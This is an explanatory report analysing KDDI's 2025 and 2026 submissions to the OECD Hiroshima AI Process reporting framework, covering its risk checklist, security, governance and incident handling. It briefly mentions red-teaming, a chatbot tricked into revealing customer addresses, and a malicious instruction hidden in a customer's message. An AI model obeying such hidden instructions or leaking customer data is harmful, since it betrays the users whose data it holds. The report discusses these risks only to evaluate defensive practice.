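# KDDI's reports under the OECD Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

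## What is the Hiroshima reporting framework, and how did KDDI come to report under it?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is a questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, runs it and publishes the answers. The questions follow a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed in 2023, when Japan held the group's presidency. The name comes from that year's summit in Hiroshima.

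KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, has reported twice under the framework. According to the first report, KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's subsidiary ELYZA develops AI models. KDDI is therefore an AI developer through ELYZA and an AI provider and user elsewhere in its business. The first questionnaire was poorly suited to this mix of roles.

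### From the summit to the questionnaire

On 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to create a "Hiroshima AI process" and hold talks on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested topics including governance, intellectual property, transparency and disinformation. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes this passage in its guide for organisations considering taking part, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The G7 published a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct in October 2023, according to a timeline in a talk by University of Tokyo researcher Arisa Ema (Ema (2025), in *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？*). In December, it endorsed both as part of a wider policy package.

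The principles give the direction and the Code gives the actions, 11 of them, for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In order, a developer should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks across a system's life;
2. deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly what its systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk;
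6. invest in security;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content;
8. prioritise research on safety and social risks;
9. direct AI at problems such as climate, health and education;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

An outsider could not tell from the Code alone whether any company followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the Code's application. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The G7 settled the final questions in December, and the OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

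The framework is softer than the word "monitor" suggests. Yoichi Iida, a ministry official who worked on the process, explained the mechanism at a University of Tokyo event in November 2025. According to his account in the event's published record, Tokyo College's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), companies report what they do, which gives users, markets and policymakers information about safety, and the trust companies earn this way brings them business. Any pressure to follow the Code comes from the people who read the reports.

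### What version 1.0 asked

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, has seven sections and 39 questions. One question takes a yes or no answer. The rest have open text boxes, and several of them contain multiple sub-questions. Each section heading names the actions in the Code that the section covers.

| Section of version 1.0 | Questions | Actions in the Code |
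|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
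| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Action 7 shows how the reporting form turns a commitment in the Code into a request for a description. Under Action 7, a developer should build and deploy reliable ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, such as watermarking, "where technically feasible". In question 5.b of the form, the OECD asks whether the organisation uses provenance detection, labelling or watermarking that lets users identify AI-generated content. If it does, the OECD also asks how, and whether the organisation draws on international standards. A company with no watermark can answer properly by saying that it has none.

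Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) encourage that kind of answer in their manual for reporting companies, *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*. They advise writing "Not yet implemented" or "Under consideration", with some background, rather than leaving a blank.

### How far a report can be trusted

Participation is voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際行動規範の「報告枠組み」について* sets out the conditions. The organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI principles. It should answer every question with information that is accurate at the time, and report once a year.

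The disclaimer above the OECD's list of reports states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and that the submitting organisation alone is responsible for their accuracy. Ema and colleagues mention no sanction for an inaccurate report. They mention only that if a report goes unchanged for more than a year, the OECD notifies the company's contact person and may eventually take the report down.

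The OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, draws on the first round of responses to summarize what companies reported about their practices. It does not audit whether the companies did what they reported.

The same caution applies to the HAIP brand, the label the OECD uses to recognise participants. Under the OECD's terms, the brand is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices nor a certification of compliance with the Code. If KDDI appears under the brand, that shows little more than that it filled in the questionnaire.

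Organisations must also leave out confidential and proprietary information, so an honest report can still omit most of what a specialist would want to see, such as internal test results.

### KDDI's first report

On the day the questionnaire opened, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named seven Japanese companies that intended to take part: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank (*Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct*, 2025). The OECD was to accept the first round of reports until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

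The current OECD site dates the publication of KDDI's report to 18 April 2025, but a 17-page PDF from the OECD's old platform, KDDI (2025), is dated 22 April. The later date probably reflects the release of the whole batch, since the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the first 19 organisations' answers became public that day.

Neither date can safely be treated as the filing date. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which is based on interviews with companies that had reported, lists those companies in order of submission, with KDDI first. But on the OECD's site, four of the Japanese companies listed after KDDI have earlier publication dates than it does.

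Koichi Takagi, of KDDI's advanced technology planning division, told the November 2025 event that he alone coordinated the whole text of the report. Tokyo College reports that he replaced "your organization" in the questions with KDDI's name and had ChatGPT draft the answers. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, he adds that the drafts took seconds to produce and drew on public sources, which avoided any worry about giving the model confidential material. KDDI staff then checked and corrected the drafts by hand, which Takagi admitted took some effort, and an executive approved the result.

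This is a sensible way to fill in a form that bars confidential information. It also explains why so many of KDDI's answers are a sentence or two and a link to a policy already on its website. The report is best read as an index to KDDI's public position on AI, with some corrections and admissions from inside the company, rather than as the product of a new internal investigation.

### Why KDDI says it took part

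KDDI gives its reason for reporting in Tokyo College's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process*, a University of Tokyo flyer that promotes the framework to other companies. The company says that "delivering trustworthy AI is essential to achieve our vision" and that the process plays a key role in making that vision a reality. Takagi describes the vision in the handbook as a society in which everyone can realise their aspirations. In the Japanese flyer, Tokyo College's *実践的AIガバナンス* (2025), KDDI instead says that it uses the process to put transparency and accountability into practice and so strengthens trust.

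Almost any company could give this reason for wanting trustworthy AI, and it doesn't explain why a company should answer 39 questions from the OECD. Takagi comes closer to explaining that in the handbook, where he names two effects. Outside the company, he says, the report makes KDDI's governance more visible and builds trust with stakeholders. Inside it, the exercise gave KDDI an occasion to review and organise its own progress. The second effect is more convincing, if only because a coordinator would see it first-hand, whereas KDDI offers no evidence that anyone trusts it more as a result.

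KDDI stayed involved after April 2025. Takagi and a colleague, Atsushi Oda, gave feedback on the handbook. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* outlines a year of voluntary work by countries and organisations that support the process. It names KDDI among those due to share knowledge about AI governance and transparency.

### Version 2.0

By 1 May 2026 only 25 organisations had reported, six more than in the first batch a year earlier. Some companies that had been through version 1.0 told Ema and colleagues that they could not work out the intent of certain questions, or whether to describe a single model or the whole company. The handbook criticised overlapping questions and a form that treated the builder of a language model and a company selling services on top of one as the same kind of respondent. Microsoft's contributors to the handbook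 proposed separate modules for model developers, application developers and deployers, with some provision for organisations that, like KDDI, are more than one of these.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says the main purpose is to widen participation, especially among small and medium-sized enterprises. Its press release describes the change as extending the framework beyond large model developers to the many other firms that develop or deploy AI.

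The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections but changes how an organisation moves through them. Respondents first state their role (model developer, application developer, deployer or other, with more than one allowed), and symbols beside each question show which roles it suits. The question about sources of training data, for instance, is for model developers, while the one about staff training is for everybody. Most questions have tick boxes followed by a text field. New questions cover agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some autonomy, including what limits the organisation places on an agent's actions and whether a person can interrupt it.

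Some of the changes in version 2.0 address specific complaints. A lawyer at the AI company ABEJA said at the November event that he had struggled with the term "unreasonable risk", which version 1.0 used without explanation in its first question. Version 2.0 has a separate question about the thresholds at which a severe risk counts as unreasonable, with a note on the forms such thresholds can take.

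Tick-boxes make reports quicker to write and much easier to compare, but they can also lose information. For example, the old question 5.b, on watermarks and labels, is now question 27, which starts with a choice of "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable". The follow-up questions, including one about research into content provenance, appear only after a "Yes". In 2025 KDDI was doing such research but had nothing in operation. An organisation in that position would now tick "No" and have to describe its research in the comment field or elsewhere in the form. The OECD does not verify ticks or written answers.

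The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0 by the launch. The OECD put the number at "more than 50", and its list includes KDDI. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to report by 1 September 2026. At a meeting in Paris, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework (G7 (2026)).

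### KDDI's second report

The OECD now lists a second KDDI report, with Q2 2026 as its reporting period and 2 October 2026 as its publication date. Thirty other reports, including some for the third quarter, have the same publication date, so the OECD evidently published a large batch at once. KDDI may have filed its report weeks or months earlier.

The 2025 report is still listed beside the new one. This is an improvement on the old platform. Ema and colleagues complained that updated reports there replaced earlier ones, so readers could no longer see what a company had changed.

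## How does KDDI say it identifies and controls AI risks?

KDDI's main tool is a checklist, which it applies when planning an AI system. Internal auditors hold interviews based on the checklist answers, outside experts advise when needed, and tests take place away from live services. KDDI did not name any model that had been through this process, publish any test results or give a threshold above which it would not accept a risk. This paragraph describes KDDI's answers in April 2025, any of which its second report may have replaced.

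### Nine principles and three outside references

The OECD first asked how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". KDDI answered that it sorts risks by use case. It starts from the values in its group AI principles and also considers Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

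Sorting by use case makes sense for a company like KDDI. The same language model may draft internal memos and advise customers on their contracts, but a mistake in the advice can cost a customer money. Elsewhere in the report, KDDI mentions drones for emergency response and AI-powered base stations that can go into a sleep mode, where mistakes would have quite different consequences. KDDI doesn't say what its risk categories are or where any of these uses would fall.

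The principles date from August 2021, according to slides by the then head of KDDI's data governance office, Kimura (2022), in *KDDIにおけるAI事例とAIガバナンスに向けた取組み*. They apply whenever a group company develops AI, uses it or supplies data for it. As KDDI sets them out on its website, they cover:

1. human dignity and individual autonomy;
2. proper use, help for users and the quality of data;
3. controllability, with human intervention in AI decisions where necessary and possible;
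4. safety of life, body and property, and the security of systems;
5. the privacy of users and third parties;
6. fairness, including attention to bias and unfair discrimination;
7. transparency, meaning that people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the AI's judgments;
8. accountability to stakeholders;
9. collaboration, meaning attention to risks that arise or grow when AI systems are connected.

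The wording is soft. Developers and users should "pay attention to" security and "make efforts" to be accountable, and a reviewer would probably struggle to fail a system on those terms alone. KDDI (2022) gave firmer interpretations in slides for a government working group. For example, where AI could endanger life, body or property, transparency means keeping logs of its inputs and outputs. KDDI also said in the slides that transparency does not require disclosing algorithms, source code or training data, which is consistent with the lack of technical detail in the 2025 report.

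The principles also predate the boom in generative AI, and none mentions copyright, disinformation or made-up facts in model output. KDDI promises to revise them as technology and international trends require, but the nine themes on its website are still the ones from 2021.

The three outside documents don't together form a classification either. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains in its guide that the EU AI Act has four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. The NIST framework has four management functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and the AI Guidelines for Business divide duties among developers, providers and users. KDDI could use all three, but it doesn't say what it took from each. It also says it is "considering" these documents in answer 1.a, but that it "adheres" to them in answer 1.g, which covers technical standards.

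KDDI also names the communications ministry and MEXT, the education ministry, as the issuers of the Guidelines. The second should be METI, the economy ministry, as the title page of the communications and economy ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) confirms. The mistake doesn't affect how KDDI manages risk, but it shows that a simple factual error could get past KDDI's own checks and onto the OECD's site.

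KDDI comes closest to describing its risk thresholds in 1.e, where it says that its internal regulations contain quantitative and qualitative criteria and that it assesses systems according to their significance. It published none of the criteria. It links to its risk management page, which describes a company-wide committee, chaired by the president, that identifies key risks and appoints an officer to deal with each. This is some reassurance that serious risks reach the top of the company, but the page doesn't specify, for example, how many wrong answers KDDI would tolerate from a chatbot.

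### From the checklist to the test environment

KDDI describes its checks in separate answers and never sets out the whole sequence, so their order here is partly inferred. As a hypothetical example of what each check might involve, suppose KDDI is planning a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about phone bills and can change a customer's contract.

KDDI would first assess the chatbot using its checklist. KDDI says that the list contains concrete examples of AI risks and that it uses the list during planning to assess whether those risks exist, an approach it calls "by design". For the chatbot, sensible items would include quoting the wrong price and revealing one customer's bill to another, but these are guesses because KDDI has not published any of the list. It also does not say who fills the list in or whether a bad answer can stop a project.

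The 2025 checklist probably grew out of a process that Kimura described in 2022. A team planning a new service contacted the data governance office, which decided whether the service needed a privacy impact assessment, a review of what the service would do with personal data. Staff checked AI risks at the same time and wrote the results into the specifications before development began.

The OECD asked about the whole life of a system in questions 1.b, on finding risks, and 2.a, on dealing with them, but KDDI answered both with the planning checklist. Early checks help because changing a plan costs less than changing a finished product. But the chatbot doesn't exist at that stage, and some of its failures will appear only when real customers use it.

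At a meeting the month before, in March 2025, Kei Narihira, a law professor at Kyushu University, advised KDDI to pass risks and incidents found in operation back to the departments that plan and design AI services, according to KDDI's *Stakeholder Dialogue in FY2024* (2024). Takagi, who coordinated the OECD report, attended. In the report, KDDI answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, but it doesn't explain how a lesson from a live service would reach the checklist.

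After the checklist, KDDI's internal auditors conduct interviews and use the checklist answers to assess whether an AI system is appropriate. For the chatbot, they would presumably interview the project team, but KDDI doesn't say whom they interview or what happens if the auditors are dissatisfied.

This is KDDI's answer to question 1.c, in which the OECD asked how organisations test whether a system is fit to leave development and gave red-teaming as its example. An auditor can ask the chatbot's designers whether they have considered a customer who tries to trick it into revealing someone else's address. A red team would try the trick and learn how the chatbot behaves, which an interview based on planning documents can't show.

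KDDI doesn't say in its OECD report whether it does red-teaming, so readers can't conclude that it does none. A plain "not yet implemented" would have been more informative. The group has people who understand attacks on AI. Kimura listed experiments with inputs designed to fool a model, with poisoned training data and with model inversion, in which an attacker tries to recover training data from a model. KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025) announced a website that collects research on such attacks and the defences against them. The OECD report doesn't link any of this research to the testing of KDDI's own products.

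KDDI might also consult its Advisory Board about the chatbot, but only if someone thought it necessary. KDDI gives no rule for deciding this and no example of an AI system on which the Board has advised. The company set up the Board in February 2021. The five members it listed in 2022 were a law professor, a practising lawyer and people from three associations and foundations, including a policy institute whose representative chaired the Board. Such a group is well placed to ask whether customers would accept a chatbot reading their bills, but nothing in the members' listed affiliations suggests that they could find ways to make it fail.

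KDDI says it relies on the Board for independent expertise. For systemic risks, meaning those that could seriously affect a whole value chain or society, it cites both the Board and the AI Governance Association, an industry body it joined in May 2024. It doesn't name any systemic risk that either body has discussed or any measure that resulted. This omission is unfortunate because a telecommunications company has obvious examples to give. Kimura's slides, for instance, describe a trial in which AI detected network faults, identified their causes and drew up recovery plans. A bad decision by such a system could affect far more people than a bad answer from a chatbot.

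KDDI says the responsible department carries out a privacy impact assessment before a service is introduced. For the chatbot, reviewers would want to know which customer records it can read and for what purpose. KDDI has made these assessments since April 2021, according to *KDDIにおけるデータ利活用とガバナンスの取組* (Yamazaki, 2025). If the 2022 process still applies, the assessment runs alongside the AI checklist rather than after the interviews.

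It is unclear whether this still applies. The 2025 report links to the 2022 slides, in which the data governance office handled both privacy assessments and the AI principles. By July 2025, Yamazaki showed privacy governance and the AI governance secretariat in different groups within a Data & AI Center. The chatbot's designers might face one joint review or two separate ones.

The OECD also asked how organisations stop their systems from revealing confidential data. KDDI points to its privacy policy, which includes measures against leaks, but KDDI describes no control specific to AI, such as a filter on what the chatbot may repeat or a limit on how long it keeps conversations.

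The last step before launch is testing, which KDDI says it does in a validation environment isolated from the commercial one. It says it also tests there "as necessary". A tester could therefore ask the chatbot to cancel a contract without cutting off a real customer's phone. This is one of the clearer answers in the report because it covers both things the OECD asked about, when and how secure testing takes place.

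KDDI is less clear about what the tests are. It says it has matched each checklist item with examples of relevant testing methods. In question 2.b, the OECD also asks how testing leads to action. KDDI doesn't say, for example, whether it would delay the launch, add a warning or accept the error if the chatbot quoted the wrong price in one test out of fifty.

### ELYZA's training data

Most of KDDI's answers concern the company as a whole, but its answer on training data describes the practices of its subsidiary ELYZA. KDDI says ELYZA aims to automatically exclude offensive, discriminatory and sexual content from this data. People then remove harmful content, following the hazard classes of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks and datasets for machine learning. ELYZA also has guidelines meant to make a model's responses sensitive to gender and minorities.

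KDDI calls these points "objectives", which is weaker than saying that ELYZA does all of this for every model. It also gives no figures, such as how much data the filters remove or how much harmful material gets past them.

The larger problem is that the OECD asked about harmful bias, and KDDI mostly answered about harmful content. These only partly overlap, since a developer can delete every insult from a dataset and still train a model on text that nearly always describes doctors as men. Finding that sort of bias requires comparing how the model treats different groups, and KDDI mentions no such comparison. The guidelines on gender and minorities come closest to addressing this bias, but KDDI doesn't explain how ELYZA checks that its models follow them.

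On copyright, KDDI says it strives to protect rights under the laws of each country and region. ELYZA manages copyright, signs licensing agreements and takes legal measures when infringement occurs. KDDI doesn't make clear whether those measures defend ELYZA's own rights or other people's. ELYZA also follows robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. ELYZA does not use data where the file forbids crawling.

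The robots.txt commitment is the most concrete in the answer, and an outsider with access to server logs could partly check it. But a novelist whose book someone has copied onto another website doesn't control that site's robots.txt, and KDDI doesn't say whether ELYZA checks datasets that others have collected. KDDI also doesn't mention any measures to stop outputs from copying existing works. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests that companies could describe how they remove duplicates from training data and compare outputs with existing works, both of which make word-for-word copying less likely.

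KDDI gives no similar description of models it buys or licenses from other developers. If the invented chatbot ran on one of those models, its customers could learn nothing from ELYZA's filters about the data behind it.

### Security

Question 2.g had five parts on security measures specific to AI. Before answering them in turn, KDDI said that it studies outside trends in AI and reflects its findings in its security rules and development guidelines.

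| What the OECD asked | What KDDI answered in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| How do you assess cybersecurity risks and strengthen the security of advanced AI systems? | It assesses systems according to their significance, under internal rules, and has regulations and guidelines for AI security. |
| How do you protect valuable assets such as unreleased model weights? | It holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification, classifies its information assets and protects them according to their importance. |
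| How do you manage vulnerabilities? | It collects vulnerability information, evaluates the effect on its systems and works with public institutions and industry associations. |
| How often do you review security measures? | At least once a year. |
| Do you have an insider-threat detection programme? | It detects threats through security monitoring. |

The certificate is some evidence of sound security management, because ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security and certification involves an outside audit. Few other claims in the report rest on more than KDDI's word. But the standard covers information security in general, and a company that manages its passwords, servers and documents well can still run a chatbot that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message. KDDI also doesn't state the certificate's scope, so a reader can't tell whether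 it covers ELYZA.

The OECD asked specifically about model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but KDDI answered about "information assets". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. KDDI's rules may well put ELYZA's weights in the most protected class, but KDDI doesn't say whether they do or who has access to the weights.

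KDDI clearly states that it conducts reviews once a year. Whether that is often enough depends on what else prompts a review. New attacks on language models can appear at any time, and KDDI doesn't say whether one would trigger a check before the next annual review.

KDDI's answer on insider threats is the least detailed of the five. An insider threat comes from someone who already has legitimate access, such as an engineer who copies model weights before leaving for a competitor. Monitoring designed to spot intruders can miss that person because the login is genuine. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the example of software that flags unusual user behaviour, combined with audit logs. KDDI's security monitoring may include these measures, but the company doesn't mention insiders in its one sentence on the subject.

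## What does KDDI disclose about governance, transparency and incidents?

KDDI gave mostly short answers about who can stop a risky AI project, what customers learn about the AI they use, and what happens when it goes wrong. It named no committee, executive or approval process for AI risk. It didn't publish the terms of use for its advanced AI systems, and it handled AI incidents through the same system as all other incidents.

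Unless another date appears, KDDI's statements here come from its April 2025 report, so its 2026 report may have replaced them.

### Who is responsible for AI risk

When the OECD asked how KDDI had built AI risk management into its governance, KDDI replied that it had established group AI principles and was committed to following them. Those principles don't specify who can approve or refuse the launch of a chatbot, for example.

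The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its guide to the questionnaire, suggests a fuller answer that names the board or committee supervising AI and describes how risk assessments and major release decisions reach the people who approve them. According to the guide, senior management takes part in decisions on AI risk at many of the organisations that reported.

KDDI probably had more governance structure than it reported. In Yamazaki's July 2025 slides, the AI governance secretariat belonged to the AI platform group of the Data & AI Center, which was part of the corporate strategy division. The division's head was a board director and appeared directly below the president on the chart. The platform group existed by March 2025, when its leader attended a meeting with an outside expert, but it is unclear whether it housed the secretariat then. Takagi's method may explain the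 omission, since a ChatGPT draft based on public policy pages is unlikely to include an internal organisation chart.

The same platform group also built KDDI's GPU infrastructure and worked with partners on foundation models. It is useful for the secretariat to be close to people who understand the technology, but this also places it among people whose job is to get AI built. A secretariat normally prepares decisions for others to make, and Yamazaki's chart doesn't show who made them.

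Version 2.0 makes this harder to leave out because the OECD now asks respondents to tick the bodies involved in AI risk, from the board of directors to an independent advisory body. Respondents are then asked which of them only advise, which decide, and who has final accountability. KDDI could tick a box for its Advisory Board, but that wouldn't answer the question about accountability.

KDDI said that "appropriate staff" take courses at KDDI DX University, its internal training programme, and that all employees receive some internal education. It gave no course content, hours or attendance figures for AI. It does publish figures for security training. According to its *Security Portal* web pages, KDDI offers security e-learning to 11,000 employees and had 321 staff with a national qualification in security in October 2025. Comparable figures for AI training would show whether the courses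 reach the people who build and buy AI systems.

The OECD also asked whether KDDI explains its risk management to users and the public. KDDI cited its security policy, its privacy policy and a web portal for each. Customers cannot learn from these disclosures how KDDI decides that an AI system is safe enough to sell.

### What users and the public can learn

The first transparency question was about documents that explain what an advanced AI system can do, where it fails and what people shouldn't use it for. KDDI answered that it shares terms of use with actual users of advanced AI systems but does not publish them. It does publish terms for services open to the public, and linked to one example, a document for a support service under its mobile brand, au.

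KDDI seems to distinguish systems it supplies to particular customers from services anyone can sign up for. According to the ministry's guide, some other reporting companies also keep such information in business contracts, so KDDI's practice isn't unusual. But terms of use are a poor substitute for what the OECD asked about. They typically set out what a customer may do and who is liable if something goes wrong. A business choosing a chatbot would also want to know how often it gives wrong answers and on which subjects.

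The OECD listed several kinds of test and evaluation results that a company might publish and asked how often it updates its documents, but KDDI addressed neither point. KDDI also didn't explain why it keeps the terms private, though the ministry says some organisations give a reason when they don't publish.

The OECD asked whether KDDI provides information about where its training data comes from, including the work of people who label it. KDDI said that it "provides data only when necessary" and leaves out trade secrets and privacy-related data. It presumably meant information about the data, not the data itself, but it didn't specify who receives this information or who decides that it is necessary. An author who suspects that ELYZA trained a model on her book could not tell from this answer whether KDDI would reply to her.

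KDDI linked to its general privacy policy for questions about personal data, prompts and outputs, but didn't point to any passage on prompts. A user who types a medical problem into a KDDI chatbot would have to search the policy to learn what happens to that text.

The OECD also asked how KDDI shares the results of its risk evaluations with other companies, governments, academics and civil society. KDDI said it does so through discussion in the AI Governance Association and through the AI Security Portal, which came out of its participation in national research projects.

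Neither channel clearly provides the information the OECD asked for. KDDI mentioned no evaluation of its own products on the portal. The Association may well be a useful place to exchange findings, but KDDI gave no example of a result it had shared there. KDDI also cited its membership in its answer about public education in AI. Membership shows that KDDI takes part in discussions, but little more.

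Language is another obstacle. KDDI's report is in English, but many of its links lead to documents marked "Japanese only", including the slides it cites for staff training and AI safety research. People who read only English can't read the supporting detail, and many Japanese customers would never look for an English questionnaire on an OECD site. According to KDDI, Narihira, the law professor, told the company at their March 2025 meeting that international reporting was important, but that it was equally vital to present the information in forms that people in Japan can easily understand.

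### Labels, watermarks and research

KDDI reported no specific mechanism for telling users that they are dealing with an AI. It cited only its principle of accountability, which includes disclosing the use of AI. The ministry's guide describes more direct methods that many organisations use, such as a message inside the product. KDDI may also show such messages.

KDDI was more direct about marking AI-generated content, saying that it was doing research and that "actual operational deployment has not yet taken place". This is one of the more useful answers in the report because it shows both what KDDI was working on and that customers could not yet use it.

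KDDI Research, a subsidiary, conducts the research, which covers images and text. For images, it is studying electronic watermarks that identify the source. Such a watermark is generally a faint pattern that software adds to an image, which viewers don't notice but other software can detect. KDDI gave no results, so it's unclear whether its watermarks survive cropping or compression.

For text, KDDI cited a 2021 paper on detecting machine translation. The method uses round-trip translation, in which software translates a passage into another language and back. Machine-translated text tends to change less in this process than text a person wrote, so a close match between the two versions suggests machine translation. This addresses a narrower problem than the OECD's question. A detector makes an informed guess about where text came from, whereas a watermark or label comes from the system that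 made the content. A test for translated text also won't necessarily recognise an essay that a chatbot wrote directly in Japanese.

KDDI Research also works on security, safety, transparency, misinformation and robustness. KDDI did not name bias, fairness or explainability, which were also on the OECD's list, although its own principles commit it to fairness and to explaining AI decisions. On wider harms, KDDI mentioned research into how AI misuse affects society. It also mentioned developing immersion cooling, which cools data-centre servers in liquid, to address AI's heavy electricity use, but gave no figure for the electricity saved.

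The questionnaire's final part concerned social benefits. Besides its drones and energy-saving base stations, KDDI listed investments in AI start-ups, including ELYZA and Sakana AI, and a project with Amazon Web Services to help businesses and local governments use generative AI where workers are scarce. The OECD had asked about work with civil society and community groups, a category that does not include Amazon. For community work, KDDI linked to a general page on its social contributions.

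### Following one fault report

KDDI's answers about incidents are spread over several sections of the questionnaire and are easier to assess together by following a single case. In this hypothetical case, a customer asks a KDDI billing chatbot about her bill and sees another customer's name and address. The steps come from KDDI's report and its Security Portal. The portal is newer than the report, so parts of the system may have changed in between.

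She would report the fault through KDDI's inquiry contact form. KDDI said all stakeholders can use this form to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and it named no separate channel for AI. One advantage of a single form is that she can report a fault without knowing what went wrong. But KDDI didn't explain who reads the messages, how quickly they are read, or how the reader would tell a serious AI fault from a billing complaint.

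KDDI stated that it had no incentive programme for the responsible disclosure of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities, which rules out a bug bounty. A customer who comes across a fault would probably report it anyway, but a security researcher has less reason to spend a week looking for a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal addresses. In version 2.0 of the reporting framework, the OECD also lists legal protection for people who report flaws, public recognition and research grants as possible incentives.

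In its human rights policy (KDDI, 2016, revised May 2026), KDDI also promises a reporting channel for people inside and outside the group, with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. In the OECD report, KDDI named human rights violations arising from new technology, including AI, as a critical concern, so someone who believed that an AI system had discriminated against her could reasonably try this channel. KDDI didn't mention the channel in its answers on AI incidents.

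If the contact staff recognise the chatbot fault as a leak and pass it on, KDDI's security rules should apply, because KDDI told the OECD that they cover vulnerabilities and incidents in all systems, including AI. KDDI explains on the Security Portal that after an incident such as an information leak, the relevant departments of a Response Headquarters meet to agree on countermeasures. If necessary, KDDI holds a Major Incident Response Meeting and brings in management. Its computer security incident response team investigates the cause and preserves evidence with help from outside bodies.

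KDDI has people on duty around the clock to monitor for attacks, but it doesn't publish its threshold for a major incident or describe what evidence it would keep from an AI system. To reproduce the chatbot's mistake, investigators would probably need the conversation, the model version and the customer records the chatbot had retrieved.

The OECD asked whether and how KDDI documents its response to incidents. KDDI answered that it "has established a risk management system to conduct these processes", which implies that it does but doesn't explain how. The ministry's guide suggests describing a central log that tracks each case from first assessment to closure, so that staff can check it later and prevent a repeat. KDDI may have such a log. In version 2.0, the OECD also invites companies to describe when an incident must go to senior leaders or outside parties.

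KDDI would then share information about the fault with public institutions and industry associations under existing arrangements. It said it does this whether or not an incident involves advanced AI. The Security Portal lists several partners, including JPCERT/CC, Japan's national coordination centre for computer security incidents, and ICT-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the communications industry. KDDI gave no rule for which incidents it shares or how soon.

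KDDI also didn't answer the OECD's question about whether the company reports AI incidents publicly. It only referred back to its arrangements with institutions and associations, and mentioned neither the customer whose address leaked nor its business clients. The month before, Narihira had said that KDDI needs to share incidents and countermeasures with the companies it supplies with AI, because different AI systems may interact across networks with unpredictable results.

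In June 2026, KDDI disclosed unauthorised access to an email system it runs for internet providers. This wasn't an AI incident, but it gives some idea of how KDDI acts under pressure. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported in *KDDI Discloses Data Breach Affecting More Than 12 Million People* that the breach affected 12,233,087 email addresses and 7,616,173 passwords. KDDI reported the breach to the privacy regulator and the communications ministry.

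The ministry formally requested a report on 24 June, the day after KDDI's first press release. KDDI later said publicly that its next steps included using AI to help check the software for further flaws and moving to more secure communication standards.

So KDDI publishes details of at least some serious incidents. But password theft is a familiar harm that regulators expect to be told about. The case doesn't show what KDDI would do if its chatbot had told thousands of people the wrong cancellation fee.

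### The Cybersecurity Annual Report

For more detail on incidents, KDDI referred the OECD to the 2024 edition of its cybersecurity report, *サイバーセキュリティアニュアルレポート 2024*. The report's opening message describes AI both as a technology that adds to security risks and as a tool that automates the analysis and monitoring of attacks.

The next edition, *Cybersecurity Annual Report 2025*, appeared on 16 March 2026, and KDDI's web summary of it again presents AI as a defensive tool. Its main example is attacks that flood a network with traffic. An attacker can send a small amount to each of many machines, staying below the alarm threshold at every one while still using up the network's capacity. Lowering the threshold risks blocking genuine customers, so KDDI uses AI to examine the character of the traffic as well as its volume.

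This work is worthwhile for a telecommunications company, but it's about using AI to protect networks. Neither the summary nor its list of contents covers failures in KDDI's own AI systems or attacks against them. A reader who follows the reference in the OECD report to learn how KDDI would handle a faulty chatbot will instead find a description of its general security organisation.

### Should AI incidents have their own system?

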